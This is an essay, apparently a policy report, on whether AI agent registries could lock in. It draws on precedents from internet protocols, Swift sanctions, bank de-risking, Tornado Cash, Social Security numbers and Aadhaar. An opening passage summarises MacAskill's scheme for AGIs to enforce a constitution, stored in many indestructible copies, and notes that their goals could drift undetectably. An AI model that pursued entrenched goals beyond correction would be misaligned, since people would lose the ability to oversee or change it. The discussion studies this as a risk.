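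1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal.
2. Give the AGI the power to enforce it, for instance by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that the AGIs now in charge have kept the same goals as they learned.

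MacAskill compares consulting the reloaded AGI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to rule on the US Constitution. Human judges gradually reinterpret a constitution, which lets a country change its norms without formally amending them, whereas the reloaded AGI would give the founders' answer every time.

Other changes could also make early choices hard to reverse. Rulers who no longer aged would have no successors. A government that could design the next generation, whether of AIs or of people, could make that generation approve of the regime, so it would hardly need to enforce anything. MacAskill worries that even a free society could fix its values in place by accident. If moral progress depends on young people who don't share their parents' assumptions, parents who chose their children's values might end it.

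MacAskill also expects fewer disruptions from outside. New inventions have upset many past regimes, but a civilisation that had already discovered nearly everything would face few surprises. A single world government would have no foreign rivals. He thinks events this century will probably reduce the variation in how good the long-term future could be by about a third. He attributes most of that reduction to causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI.

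Critics have doubted the historical pattern behind this argument. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compared society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools, and claimed that history shows early plasticity followed by rigidity. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) called that claim about history contentious. Some supporters have also had doubts. Holden Karnofsky, who argued that this could be the most important century in history, admitted in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his own discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied some of the missing detail.

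MacAskill argues that societies could stop changing even though they always have changed, just as a roulette wheel looks unpredictable until the ball settles. The comparison shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change, but friction stops a roulette wheel, and the comparison doesn't show that society has an equivalent. His case for one rests on the four steps and the absence of rivals. The constitution could still fall if an AGI's goals drifted in a way that its makers couldn't detect, or if a second power stayed strong enough to interfere.

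### Decades and forever

Railway gauges and coal wagons show that an early choice can persist for decades or even centuries, but not that it can persist without limit. Some of these choices ended abruptly when somebody had enough authority and a good enough reason to change them. Unlimited persistence needs further conditions. Riedel's definition, which *What is lock-in?* quotes, requires a singleton, meaning a world with one highest decision-maker, whose values never change. A registry that shops consult before selling kettles is far from meeting that definition.

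MacAskill finds the term "lock-in" awkward because it suggests a state that nobody can leave, and he is at least as worried about rulers who could change their minds but never do. He prefers "persistent path-dependence" and follows Finnveden and colleagues in treating lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty about how things will turn out. Under that definition, there is no sharp boundary between a rule that is hard to change and one that is locked in.

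He does describe how limited persistence could become unlimited, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that secures its power for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to develop the means to hold power for another forty, and so on. He adds that the world might at first commit only to some minimal moral norms, and that this could lead to much more extensive lock-in. Enforcement infrastructure could contribute to this, since a system that can exclude unsafe agents might be used a decade later to exclude the agents of political opponents.

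Whether the process could continue forever depends on the odds at each stage. Suppose the government has a 90% chance of surviving each period, the first period lasts ten years, and each later one is twice as long as the one before. Ten periods would add up to 10,230 years, and the government would have about a 35% chance of surviving them all. After thirty periods its chance would be about 4%, and it would keep falling towards zero. To last indefinitely, the government would have to keep reducing its risk of failure, and quickly. MacAskill expects better technology to make that possible. The history of keyboards, wagons and railways can't confirm this, because none of their defenders could systematically make each reform less likely to succeed than the last.

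The more immediate concern, which doesn't require AGI or a world government, is that when shops' software automatically refuses revoked agents, no clerk or shopkeeper can decline to enforce a rule the way the English juries did. Opponents of a rule might still get it changed openly, but they would have lost one of the oldest ways of learning that the public no longer supports it.

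## Internet protocols: which choices stuck and which were reversed

Internet protocols are a closer precedent for agent registries than keyboards or coal wagons, because they are rules in software that many independent organisations run, and engineers have often tried to change them after seeing how the first version affected users. Some changes have taken decades, but one happened within days because a law required it.

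### Running out of addresses

Version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4) uses 32-bit addresses, which allows about 4 billion of them. Its designers expected every device to have its own address, so that any device could contact any other directly. By 1990 engineers could see that the addresses would run out. The IETF settled on a successor, IPv6, in 1994 and published a full specification in December 1998. IPv6 addresses have 128 bits, which provides more than enough for every device.

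IPv4 and IPv6 devices can't communicate directly, so a company that installed IPv6 had to keep IPv4 too, and it got little for the expense. APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024), a history from the registry that allocates addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, notes that IPv6 was no faster or more secure. Neither software developers nor internet providers saw any point in supporting IPv6 until the other did. Early methods for sending IPv6 traffic across IPv4 networks also failed often, one in 20 to 30% of connections and another in about 40%.

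Meanwhile, providers turned to network address translation (NAT), which lets many devices share one address. A provider could install NAT on its own, whereas IPv6 was useful only if others had it too. *IP Addresses through 2025* (Huston, 2026) estimates that over 30 billion devices now share about 3 billion addresses.

Many engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) disliked network address translation (NAT) because it put equipment between devices that were supposed to communicate directly. The IETF resisted standardising it, perhaps for fear of legitimising it. Manufacturers built it anyway, and programmers have had to work around the differences between their versions. If engineers refuse to standardise some form of agent identification in the hope of preventing it, companies could likewise build it anyway, each with a different version.

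In April 2026, Google found for the first time that half its users reached it over IPv6. APNIC's own estimate was lower, at 42%, because it weights each country by its number of internet users (*Google hits 50% IPv6*, APNIC, 2026). Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, objected that IPv6 made up only about 10% of traffic at a large exchange in Seattle. That figure may be too low for the whole internet, since providers store popular videos inside their own networks and much of that traffic never crosses an exchange. In 2024, APNIC projected that the transition to IPv6 would finish in late 2045, 47 years after the specification, if the recent trend continued at the same pace.

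APNIC's 2026 article argues that this slow progress is not a failure, because providers had sensible reasons to keep using equipment they had paid for. Huston is more pessimistic and expects the network to fragment. The original ideal was that devices would contact each other directly. Most now contact servers, usually run by companies, and software that couldn't work behind NAT has fallen out of use, though no legislature or standards body decided that this should happen.

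Latecomers have paid most of the cost. At the start of 2026, the registry for North America held 45% of allocated IPv4 addresses and Africa's held 3%. In 2024 an address sold for about $30 to $40. Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services* reports that Amazon charges its cloud customers half a cent an hour for an IPv4 address, or about $44 a year. Some newer companies, such as the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio, avoided much of this cost by building mainly on IPv6. Address sharing also made it harder for websites to tell visitors apart by IP address, which is one reason they want Web Bot Auth.

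### Email that anyone could forge

The rules for sending email, which date from 1982, let anyone run a mail server without permission. They also let a sender put any address on the "From" line, so criminals could pose as banks.

Engineers later added three checks:

- SPF, specified in 2006, lets the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @) list the servers allowed to send its mail.
- DKIM, from 2007, adds a cryptographic signature to each message.
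- DMARC, from 2012, checks that a valid SPF or DKIM result matches the domain on the "From" line. It also lets the domain's owner ask receivers to take no action on failures, treat them as suspicious, or reject them.

Mail without these checks still arrived, so domain owners could adopt them gradually or ignore them. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF records on 56.5% of 12 million domains.

Adoption was much faster when someone could require it. In 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt DMARC with the strictest policy. The share using it rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026).

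Google imposed a weaker rule on a much larger group. Since February 2024, it has required anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to authenticate them and publish a DMARC policy. DMARC use among the 1.8 million most popular domains rose from 27.2% in 2023 to 52.1% in 2026, according to figures relayed by DuoCircle, an email security company. Valimail, which also sells email security services, says Google reported 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024.

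Google's rule accepts a policy that asks receivers to do nothing about forgeries, and about 56% of the DMARC records in DuoCircle's figures set such a policy. Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* describes an August 2026 scan of busier domains. In that scan, 58.1% of domains had a DMARC policy, and 64% of those asked receivers to quarantine or reject messages that failed the check, or about 37% of all domains scanned. Many owners seem to have done only what Google required.

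Google's rule for bulk senders is probably a good one, but no legislature approved it. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says that a sender who crosses the threshold even once is permanently a "bulk sender", however little mail it sends afterwards. Google receives enough of the world's mail that it could add enforcement to email, an open system, more than forty years after it was designed.

An earlier decision by Yahoo did more damage. Criminals were sending Yahoo users mail that appeared to come from Yahoo, so in April 2014 the company asked receivers to reject any yahoo.com message that failed DMARC. Mailing lists forward their members' messages and often add a footer, which breaks the signature. John Levine, who ran mailing lists, described the result in *Yahoo addresses a security problem by breaking every mailing list* (2014). Gmail, Hotmail and others rejected legitimate messages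 that Yahoo users had sent through lists. List software could then take the rejections as a sign that the recipients' addresses were dead and unsubscribe people who had never used Yahoo.

List operators had to change their software, usually by replacing the author's address with one of their own. Levine later helped edit the revised DMARC standard, which the IETF published in May 2026. Herr and Levine (2026), in *RFC 9989 DMARC*, advise domains whose users post to mailing lists not to ask receivers to reject messages that fail DMARC. They also forbid receivers to reject a message solely because the domain asks them to, but concede that their advice is unlikely to change what receivers do. The IETF could not stop a practice that Yahoo's decision had helped establish twelve years earlier.

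### A new protocol disguised as the old one

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. Its designers planned for change by having the browser send the number of the newest version it supported and the server reply with the newest version both supported.

This should have made TLS 1.3 easy to introduce. But Sullivan, then at Cloudflare, recounts in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* that in many scans, over 3% of servers disconnected when a browser offered it. The version number had changed so rarely that programmers hadn't noticed their software couldn't handle a new one. Engineers call this ossification, and Sullivan borrows a comparison with a door hinge that rusts shut because nobody opens the door.

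The designers of TLS 1.3 moved the new version number to a part of the message that old servers would ignore. They then had trouble with middleboxes, the equipment that companies and mobile networks use to inspect or filter traffic. In a February 2017 trial between Chrome and Gmail, 98.3% of TLS 1.2 connections succeeded, compared with 92.3% of TLS 1.3 connections.

In October, Eric Rescorla, the editor of TLS 1.3, gave the IETF's TLS group two options. Browsers could retry failed connections with the old version, or the group could adapt TLS 1.3 to work with the middleboxes. Browsers had retried with older versions before, which let an attacker fake a failure to push a browser onto an obsolete version. In 2014 researchers published POODLE, an attack that exploited this.

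The group chose to adapt by making TLS 1.3 imitate a resumed TLS 1.2 connection, including a dummy message. In Chrome's tests of this design, 98.8% of connections succeeded, slightly more than with TLS 1.2. Chrome and Firefox switched TLS 1.3 on for everyone in 2018. By June 2025, 75.3% of popular websites supported it, according to a survey by the security firm Qualys that SSL Insights cites.

The old design therefore delayed TLS 1.3 by a year or more and left it with some permanent clutter, but it didn't lock in a value. Rescorla called the changes superficial and said they didn't alter the cryptography, and the new version hides more from middleboxes than the old one did. *Low-Power IoT Communication Security* (2020) reports that the designers of DTLS, a related protocol, could still change their messages freely. This may be because less equipment inspects that traffic.

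An agent registry could ossify in a more harmful way. Suppose its rules allow a principal to be a person, a company or any category a legislature adds later. For ten years, every entry names a person or a company, and shops' fraud software starts treating anything else as an error. If the legislature then recognises agents without owners, the shops' software will reject them even though the registry accepts them. Engineers have techniques for keeping unused options working, but these don't catch every problem. A tool from Cloudflare (2026) checks for connections that fail because equipment can't handle the larger opening messages used in post-quantum encryption.

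### How the web became encrypted

Early websites sent pages unencrypted, so anyone who controlled part of the route could see what a visitor was reading. Encryption was available from the mid-1990s, but most sites used it only for passwords and payments. To use encryption, a site needed a certificate to prove its identity, and certificates cost money and were troublesome to install.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic governments were collecting. The IETF, which had already declined to design its protocols for wiretapping, responded in May 2014 with *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258), by Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig. It said that protocol designers should make mass monitoring harder where they could. The policy applied regardless of the motive, because a government, an advertiser and a criminal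 could all use the same methods.

A standards body made this value judgment openly, about infrastructure that had been running for decades. The body couldn't make existing websites use encryption, but other organisations had ways to encourage it. Google began to favour encrypted sites in its search results in 2014. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service, began issuing free, automatic certificates in late 2015. In 2018 Chrome started labelling unencrypted pages "Not secure", which gave shops and newspapers a strong reason to switch.

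When Let's Encrypt opened, browsers loaded less than 40% of pages over an encrypted connection, by its own account. In July 2026, encryption covered 94.59% of all requests on Cloudflare's network and 98.9% of those from humans, according to TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). The figure for China, where Cloudflare has little presence, was 86.79%. Page loads and requests are different measures, and Cloudflare handles only part of the web's traffic, but these differences can't account for most of the rise.

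It is hard to say how much RFC 7258 contributed to the spread of web encryption, because Snowden's revelations, free certificates and browser warnings encouraged it too. Each site could also switch when it liked, because encrypted and unencrypted sites could operate side by side and visitors' browsers already supported encryption. A company installing IPv6, by contrast, had to wait for others.

### The public directory of domain owners

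WHOIS is the closest of these precedents to an agent registry. It began in 1982 as a directory of network users and became a public record of who owned each internet domain. People who registered a domain usually had to let the registrar that sold it publish their names, postal and email addresses, and telephone numbers. This helped people trace fraudsters, but it also helped spammers and exposed the home addresses of people who ran political or personal websites.

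European data protection authorities objected in 2003 to the publication of domain name registrants' personal details. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates domain names, kept requiring it through its contracts with registrars. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Eight days earlier, ICANN had adopted a temporary policy that let registrars withhold most personal details.

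Many registrars hid the details of customers outside Europe too. Interisle Consulting Group, a research firm, estimated in 2021 that 86.5% of domain owners could not be identified through WHOIS, up from 24% before the change. Its count included owners who used privacy services as well as those whose details registrars had removed. Interisle argued that registrars were hiding far more than the law required. Police, trademark lawyers and people investigating online fraud had to ask for information they used to look up themselves.

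The change to WHOIS is strong evidence that a rule requiring disclosure of names can be reversed even after many people depend on it. Investigators and trademark owners had relied on WHOIS for years and fought to keep it, much as shops might defend a registry that disclosed the names of AI agents' principals. They lost because a legislature had made privacy a legal requirement and ICANN could change the rule for hundreds of registrars at once.

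The technical change was also unusually easy. Registrars kept most of the data but stopped publishing it, so no website or browser had to be rebuilt. Agreeing on a permanent policy took much longer, and ICANN's took full effect only in August 2025. A 2022 European directive also requires registrars to check owners' details and disclose them to people with a legitimate reason. Europe has therefore moved from publishing names to releasing them on request, much like the escrow arrangement in Hadfield's August design. The change didn't undo earlier disclosures, because companies had copied old WHOIS records and still sell access to them.

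### Privacy signals that websites could ignore

Do Not Track was meant to give people a choice about online advertising. A browser added a short signal to each request, asking websites not to track its user. Privacy researchers proposed it in 2009, Firefox added it in 2011, and the other main browsers followed. The signal couldn't stop a website from tracking anyone, and US law didn't require websites to obey it.

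The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, formed a group in 2011 to decide what obeying the Do Not Track signal would mean. Privacy advocates wanted websites to collect less data, while many advertisers would agree only to stop showing targeted advertisements. In 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default. Advertisers replied that a default setting didn't express a user's choice, and their main trade association said its members need not honour a signal sent that way. The association left the W3C group in 2013, and the group closed in January 2019 without a finished standard.

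Apple removed the signal from Safari that year because websites could use it to help recognise a particular browser, so people who had turned it on to avoid tracking may have become slightly easier to track. Firefox dropped it in 2025.

From 2002, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) let websites publish their privacy policies in a form that browsers could read. Microsoft's Internet Explorer blocked some cookies from sites without a suitable policy, but couldn't check whether a policy was true. In 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University examined about 33,000 sites with short P3P policies and found errors in roughly a third. Some sites had copied text whose only effect was to get their cookies past the browser. An agent registry that checked only whether each field was filled in would encourage similar behaviour.

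Leaving enforcement out of Do Not Track favoured those who benefited from existing practice. Websites went on tracking people, and advertising companies built larger businesses on the data, which gave them more to lose from any later restriction. This supports Hadfield's case for building enforcement early. Her critics can point out that the signal did not identify anyone or give anyone the power to exclude others, so its failure did none of the damage they fear from a registry.

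A later signal, Global Privacy Control, works in much the same way but has legal force in some places. California requires many businesses to treat it as a request not to sell or share a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that alleged, among other things, that it had ignored the signal. Officials could enforce the law by testing websites, so browsers did not have to identify their users. Officials could similarly test whether shops obeyed a rule about AI agents without recording who sent each agent.

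### Who could act and who paid

| Change | Who could act | Could old and new run together? | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 to IPv6 | Each network, but with little benefit until others acted | Yes, at the expense of running both | Networks that arrived late |
| Email authentication | Large mail providers | Yes | Senders and mailing lists |
| TLS 1.2 to 1.3 | Browsers and websites, if middleboxes let them | Yes, once TLS 1.3 was in disguise | Designers and browser makers |
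| Web encryption | Each website, under pressure from browser makers | Yes | Website owners, and networks that monitored traffic |
| Closing WHOIS | ICANN and registrars, under pressure from European law | Yes, since registrars only had to hide some fields | Investigators and trademark owners |
| Do Not Track | Websites and advertisers | Yes | Advertisers would have lost money, so users went on being tracked |

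Letting old and new systems run together helped most of these changes start, but didn't ensure that they would finish. A network can run IPv4 and IPv6 side by side indefinitely, and a domain owner can publish a DMARC policy that requests no action against mail that fails the checks.

Who bore the burden of a change seems to matter more. Google could demand authenticated mail because senders would do most of the work, and browser makers could push websites towards encryption because the websites would have to install it. Do Not Track depended on advertisers acting against their own interests, and they refused. Many registrars likewise kept publishing WHOIS data until European law made publishing it more expensive than withholding it.

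Shops that use an agent registry could therefore easily add a requirement that burdened principals. Removing the principals' names would be harder, because that would burden the shops themselves. A law could still force them to, as the GDPR did with WHOIS, but a request from a standards body probably wouldn't be enough.

Most of the successful changes also relied on a few powerful organisations. A handful of companies make nearly all browsers, Gmail receives a large share of the world's email, and ICANN's contracts bind registrars everywhere. IPv6 had no such organisation behind it. The concentration of power that critics fear in an agent registry may make the registry's mistakes easier to correct, if the people in charge want to correct them or a court can force them to.

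### The changes nobody remembers

These six cases can't show how often internet standards become locked in, because people remember the cases that caused long arguments or visible damage and write little about changes that go smoothly.

IPv4's designers originally handed out addresses in blocks of a few fixed sizes, which wasted many of them. In the early 1990s the IETF switched to blocks of variable size, and engineers quickly adapted the software that directs traffic. Browser makers also dropped SSL 3.0, an ancestor of TLS, soon after the POODLE attack in 2014. Few connections still used it, so few people noticed. Yet Sullivan reports that more than 10% of surveyed websites still supported it three years later.

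The opposite error, underestimating lock-in, is harder to correct. Engineers may see a harmful choice in a protocol, decide that changing it would be hopeless and never write a proposal. Lock-in would then be at its most complete, but historians would have no failed reform to find. The lack of proposals to add voting or human escalation to A2A could be an early sign of this, or it could simply reflect a lack of demand.

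## Payment networks and identity numbers: systems put to new uses

Lock-in theory is about choices that persist after they lose support. The histories of payment networks and identity numbers show a different danger, called function creep, in which a system is used for purposes beyond its original one. The intentions of the people who built these systems lost influence within a few decades, but the power to watch people or shut them out remained, and later officials used it for their own aims. An agent registry could suffer from function creep even if all its rules were easy to change, since new uses would then be easy to add.

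### A messaging service for banks

When a bank in Lyon pays a bank in Seoul, it has to send instructions that the other bank can trust. Until the 1970s, banks used telegrams and telex, which were slow and insecure. First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed a private replacement, and other banks worried about depending on a competitor's system. In 1973, 239 banks from 15 countries founded a cooperative, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (Swift), to build a shared system, according to Swift's *Our story*. Swift opened its network in 1977 to 518 institutions in 22 countries. The network carries payment messages but doesn't hold the money.

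In *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Farrell and Newman explain how governments came to use Swift. By 2016 the network served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. Swift had refused to admit the French post office, La Poste, because it wasn't a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission found that Swift had a monopoly, and Swift had to open its network more widely. The ruling was meant to protect newcomers such as La Poste, but it also helped the network grow, which made Swift more useful to any government that could give it orders.

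In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked Swift for records. Swift refused, arguing that it was like a telephone company and that officials should ask the banks. It resisted pressure for most of the decade. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas. These were much harder to resist because Swift kept a duplicate set of records in Virginia to protect banks from losing their data, which put the records within reach of American law.

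The Treasury searched the records in secret until newspapers exposed the programme in 2006. Swift then reorganised its storage so that, from the end of 2009, messages between European banks stayed in Europe, which meant the Americans needed the European Union's consent. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 and accepted a revised one in July. The revised agreement required Europol, the EU's police agency, to check that each American request was no broader than necessary, and it allowed the Treasury to keep the data for at most five years.

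In 2011 the data protection body that supervised Europol reported that the written requests were too vague to check and that Europol had approved them anyway. Farrell and Newman add that the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly approved of the searches as long as the Americans shared what they found. Parliament had used its veto to win some written limits, but Europol, which enforced them, also received leads from the programme.

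### From watching banks to cutting them off

Farrell and Newman argue that network effects tend to concentrate commercial networks around a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can acquire two powers. The first, the panopticon effect, is the ability to see what passes through the hub. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch every inmate. The second, the choke-point effect, is the ability to stop others from using the hub. To gain either power, the government also needs laws and agencies that let it direct the hub's operator.

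American and European officials first used Swift as a choke point against Iran. Nineteen Iranian banks and 25 other institutions relied on the network in 2010. In January 2012 a campaign group led by prominent American policymakers accused Swift of helping Iran pay for its nuclear programme. The next month a US Senate committee approved language that would have let the government punish Swift, and in March the EU forbade Swift to serve the Iranian banks under its sanctions. Swift's chief executive called disconnecting them "extraordinary and unprecedented". Iran made their return a priority in the talks that produced the 2015 nuclear deal, and many of them rejoined in 2016.

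The United States left the deal in 2018 and threatened Swift again. This time the EU objected, but Swift disconnected the main Iranian banks, saying it wanted to protect the stability of the financial system. Britain, France and Germany set up a separate payment channel, INSTEX, in 2019. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023.

Six days after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the EU ordered seven Russian banks disconnected from SWIFT, the interbank messaging network. It added Sberbank, the country's largest bank, in June, but spared Gazprombank, which handled payments for the gas that Europe was still buying. The campaign against Iran's banks had taken years. Officials could act faster against Russia partly because they already had a legal method and a precedent. Russia had been building its own messaging system since 2014, when Western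 politicians first proposed excluding it from SWIFT.

Governments chose these exclusions openly, and many people thought them justified. But Swift's founding purpose of sending bank messages faster did not affect which banks it could serve once governments had decided.

The United States also has authority over many of the internet's main hubs, but Farrell and Newman found that it used them much more for surveillance than for exclusion. American officials could oblige technology companies to hand over data but had few ways to make them cut off another country. Successive governments also believed that an open internet served American interests. A law can therefore allow one of these uses without the other. A statute on agent registries, for example, could let officials read an agent's record with a court order but give them no power to suspend the agent.

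### Banks that drop doubtful customers

Know-your-customer rules require a bank to identify its customers and to watch for signs of crime. Governments tightened these rules after 2001, and the penalties for handling criminals' money or evading sanctions became severe. HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion in 2012, and BNP Paribas almost $9 billion in 2014. Many banks responded by "de-risking", or dropping whole categories of customers instead of judging each one.

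De-risking has particularly damaged correspondent banking. A small bank in Belize can't easily make dollar payments by itself, so it keeps an account with a larger bank in New York, its correspondent. If the correspondent earns $20,000 a year from the account and spends $30,000 checking the small bank's customers, it will probably close the account, even if it has never found anything wrong.

In a World Bank survey published in 2015, about half of the banking authorities and three-quarters of the large international banks reported a decline in correspondent banking relationships. The International Monetary Fund found that by spring 2016 only two of Belize's nine banks still had correspondents offering full services. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements later calculated that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018, although the value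 of payments rose. Low profits and mergers explain some of this decline. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of American nonprofits working abroad also reported difficulties with banks.

No legislature had decided to cut Belize off from the dollar. FATF, whose standards underlie most know-your-customer rules, said in 2014 that banks should assess customers case by case. But its statement did not change banks' incentives, because a bank may lose billions by serving a money launderer and loses only a small fee by turning away an honest charity.

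Shops could face a similar imbalance under Hadfield's plan to penalize businesses that don't check registration. If regulators could fine a shop for serving an unregistered agent but not for refusing a registered one, a cautious shop would accept agents only from three or four large companies. Shops would then turn away far more agents than the registry's rules required. Relaxing the rules might not change this, because shops would still have little to gain by serving the agents they had refused.

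### Sanctions on software with no owner

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users deposit a fixed amount, such as one ether, into a shared pool. They later withdraw it to a new address with a zero-knowledge proof, as in Anonymous Bot Authentication, so the withdrawal doesn't reveal which deposit was theirs. In 2020 the developers gave up the ability to alter the main programs or switch them off.

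The US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, including $455 million that North Korean hackers had stolen. The list mostly names people, companies and their property, but this entry covered software that nobody could turn off. Americans could no longer legally use the software, even to keep a salary or a donation private.

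Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury over its sanctions, with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. A district judge in Texas ruled against them in 2023, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in November 2024. Sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest. The appeals judges held that programs which nobody could own, control or keep others from using were not property, and left it to Congress to update the law. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

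The courts reversed this new use of sanctions, but it took 31 months and plaintiffs with a rich backer. Prosecutors pursued the developers separately, and in August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The sanctions ruling didn't protect services whose owners can control them. Most AI agents run on a company's servers, so their principals could seldom make the argument that worked for Tornado Cash.

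### A number for pensions

In 1936 the US government needed to record the earnings of tens of millions of workers for its new pension scheme, and names weren't enough to tell them apart. In New York, men named Fred Smith had so much trouble with each other's creditors that they formed a corporation to help identify themselves. *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009), an official history, reports that officials ruled out fingerprints because the public associated them with crime. They chose a nine-digit number whose sole purpose was to track earnings, and issued 35 million in the first eight months. They also promised to keep applicants' information confidential, and in 1937 made that promise their first regulation.

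Other uses began almost at once. State unemployment offices adopted the number, and some employers preferred applicants who already had one, so officials soon gave a number to anyone who asked. Federal uses then accumulated:

- In 1943 President Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use the number in any new system of permanent accounts for individuals.
- In 1962 the tax service adopted it.
- In 1970 Congress required banks to obtain it from all their customers, an early know-your-customer rule.
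- In 1976 Congress let states demand it for taxes, benefits and driving licences.
- In 1986 Congress required it for every child over five whom a taxpayer claimed as a dependant.
- In 1996 Congress extended it to marriage licences, divorce decrees and death certificates.

From 1946, new Social Security cards carried the words "not for identification", according to the Social Security Administration's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In 1961 officials amended the disclaimer to permit "Social Security and Tax Purposes", according to the agency's *Version History*, and in 1972 they dropped it.

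The disclaimer had been accurate, because for decades officials issued numbers on the applicant's word alone. In 1938 a manufacturer sold wallets containing a sample card with a secretary's real number on it, and 5,755 people were using that number as their own by 1943. But the disclaimer wasn't binding, and federal law generally left businesses free to ask for the number.

Some officials foresaw the problem. In 1971 a task force inside the agency recommended against promoting the number as an identifier. A 1973 government report opposed a national identifier and said this number was unsuitable as one. Congress responded with the Privacy Act of 1974, which stopped government bodies from denying people a right or benefit for withholding their number. But the act exempted older record systems, and the 1976 law on taxes and licences removed much of the remaining protection.

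Congress approved many of these uses, often for good reasons such as catching tax cheats, but it never voted to create a national identifier. Because the number already existed, each new use looked cheap. For example, legislators would reject a rule that saved the public $5 million if officials had to spend $50 million on a new identification system, but they might well accept it if officials could add a line to a form for $1 million. Fifty such decisions could each make sense and together produce the national identifier that the 1973 report had opposed.

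Thieves wanted Social Security numbers because many organisations treated knowing a person's number as proof of identity. The Federal Trade Commission estimated that as many as 9 million Americans had their identities stolen each year. Congress stopped requiring the number on driving licences in 1999, and in 2008 President George W. Bush made its use in new federal record systems optional. About 42 million Medicare cards showed the number in 2004, and the government began replacing such cards in 2018. Fewer people can now read the number off a card, but employers, banks and the tax service still collect it. The Social Security Administration had issued 548.3 million numbers by August 2025.

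### Aadhaar

India chose biometrics, which American officials had avoided. It set up the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) in 2009 and began issuing Aadhaar numbers in September 2010. Each 12-digit number is linked to a record of a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. The main aim was to get food, fuel and other subsidies to the people entitled to them, many of whom had no reliable documents.

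Aadhaar operated for more than five years without a statute of its own. From 2013 the Supreme Court issued interim orders that nobody should lose benefits for lacking a number, but officials kept finding new uses for it. When Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act in March 2016, the system already covered most of the population, and the government announced the billionth enrolment the following month.

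On 26 September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld the Act but struck down parts of it. The table gives the majority's main decisions, as summarised in the Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of Aadhaar Act*.

| Use or power | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| Welfare benefits and subsidies | The government could still require Aadhaar |
| Income tax | Taxpayers still had to link Aadhaar to their tax number |
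| Bank accounts and mobile phones | Compulsory linking was unconstitutional |
| Elementary schooling and major exams | Authorities could not require Aadhaar |
| Identity checks by private companies | The court removed the provision that allowed them |
| Records of identity checks | Officials could keep them for six months, not five years |
| Disclosure for national security | The court struck down the existing power |
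| Children | Parents had to consent, and children could opt out as adults |

The majority thought that Aadhaar collected little data and helped poor people live with dignity. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud dissented, holding that the whole programme had violated fundamental rights since 2009. He argued that technical failures had denied people their benefits, and that a compromised biometric system can never be made secure again. People can't change their fingerprints as they would a password. The court accepted the enrolments from before the Act, so the billion existing records stayed in the system.

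The limits on private companies soon weakened. On the day of the ruling, Laursen wrote in *India’s Biometric ID System Registered 1 Billion People* (2018) that companies would have to find another way to track their customers. But the judgment said that "there may not be a problem" if someone volunteered an Aadhaar card as proof of identity. The software industry group iSPIRT cited this passage in *Why the SC ruling on ‘Private Players’ use of Aadhaar doesn’t say what you think it does* to argue that companies could still use the system.

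The government issued a temporary law on 2 March 2019, and Parliament replaced it with a permanent one in July. Customers could now choose to use Aadhaar to open a bank account or get a phone connection, as ThePrint reported, and companies that misused the data faced a penalty of 10 million rupees. PRS Legislative Research's *Explained what are the latest changes to Aadhaar* notes that UIDAI would also decide which organisations could use the system. How freely customers can choose depends on the alternatives, since few would wait ten days for a bank account they could open in ten minutes with Aadhaar.

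In January 2025 the government went further and invited private companies in fields such as online shopping, travel and health to apply for official approval to check customers' identities through Aadhaar, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Notification of Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance* (2025). By September 2026 the system was handling about 100 million checks a day, and UIDAI was preparing for 250 to 300 million, according to Business Today's *UIDAI launches new face authentication software development kit to ease Aadhaar access* (2026). UIDAI has also approved 300 organisations for offline checks, which don't consult the central database, the Daily Pioneer's *UIDAI onboards 300 offline verification seeking entities* (2026) reports. It is planning changes for Indians abroad too, Macdonald writes in *UIDAI plans Aadhaar reforms for Indians abroad as it broadens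 domestic use* (2026).

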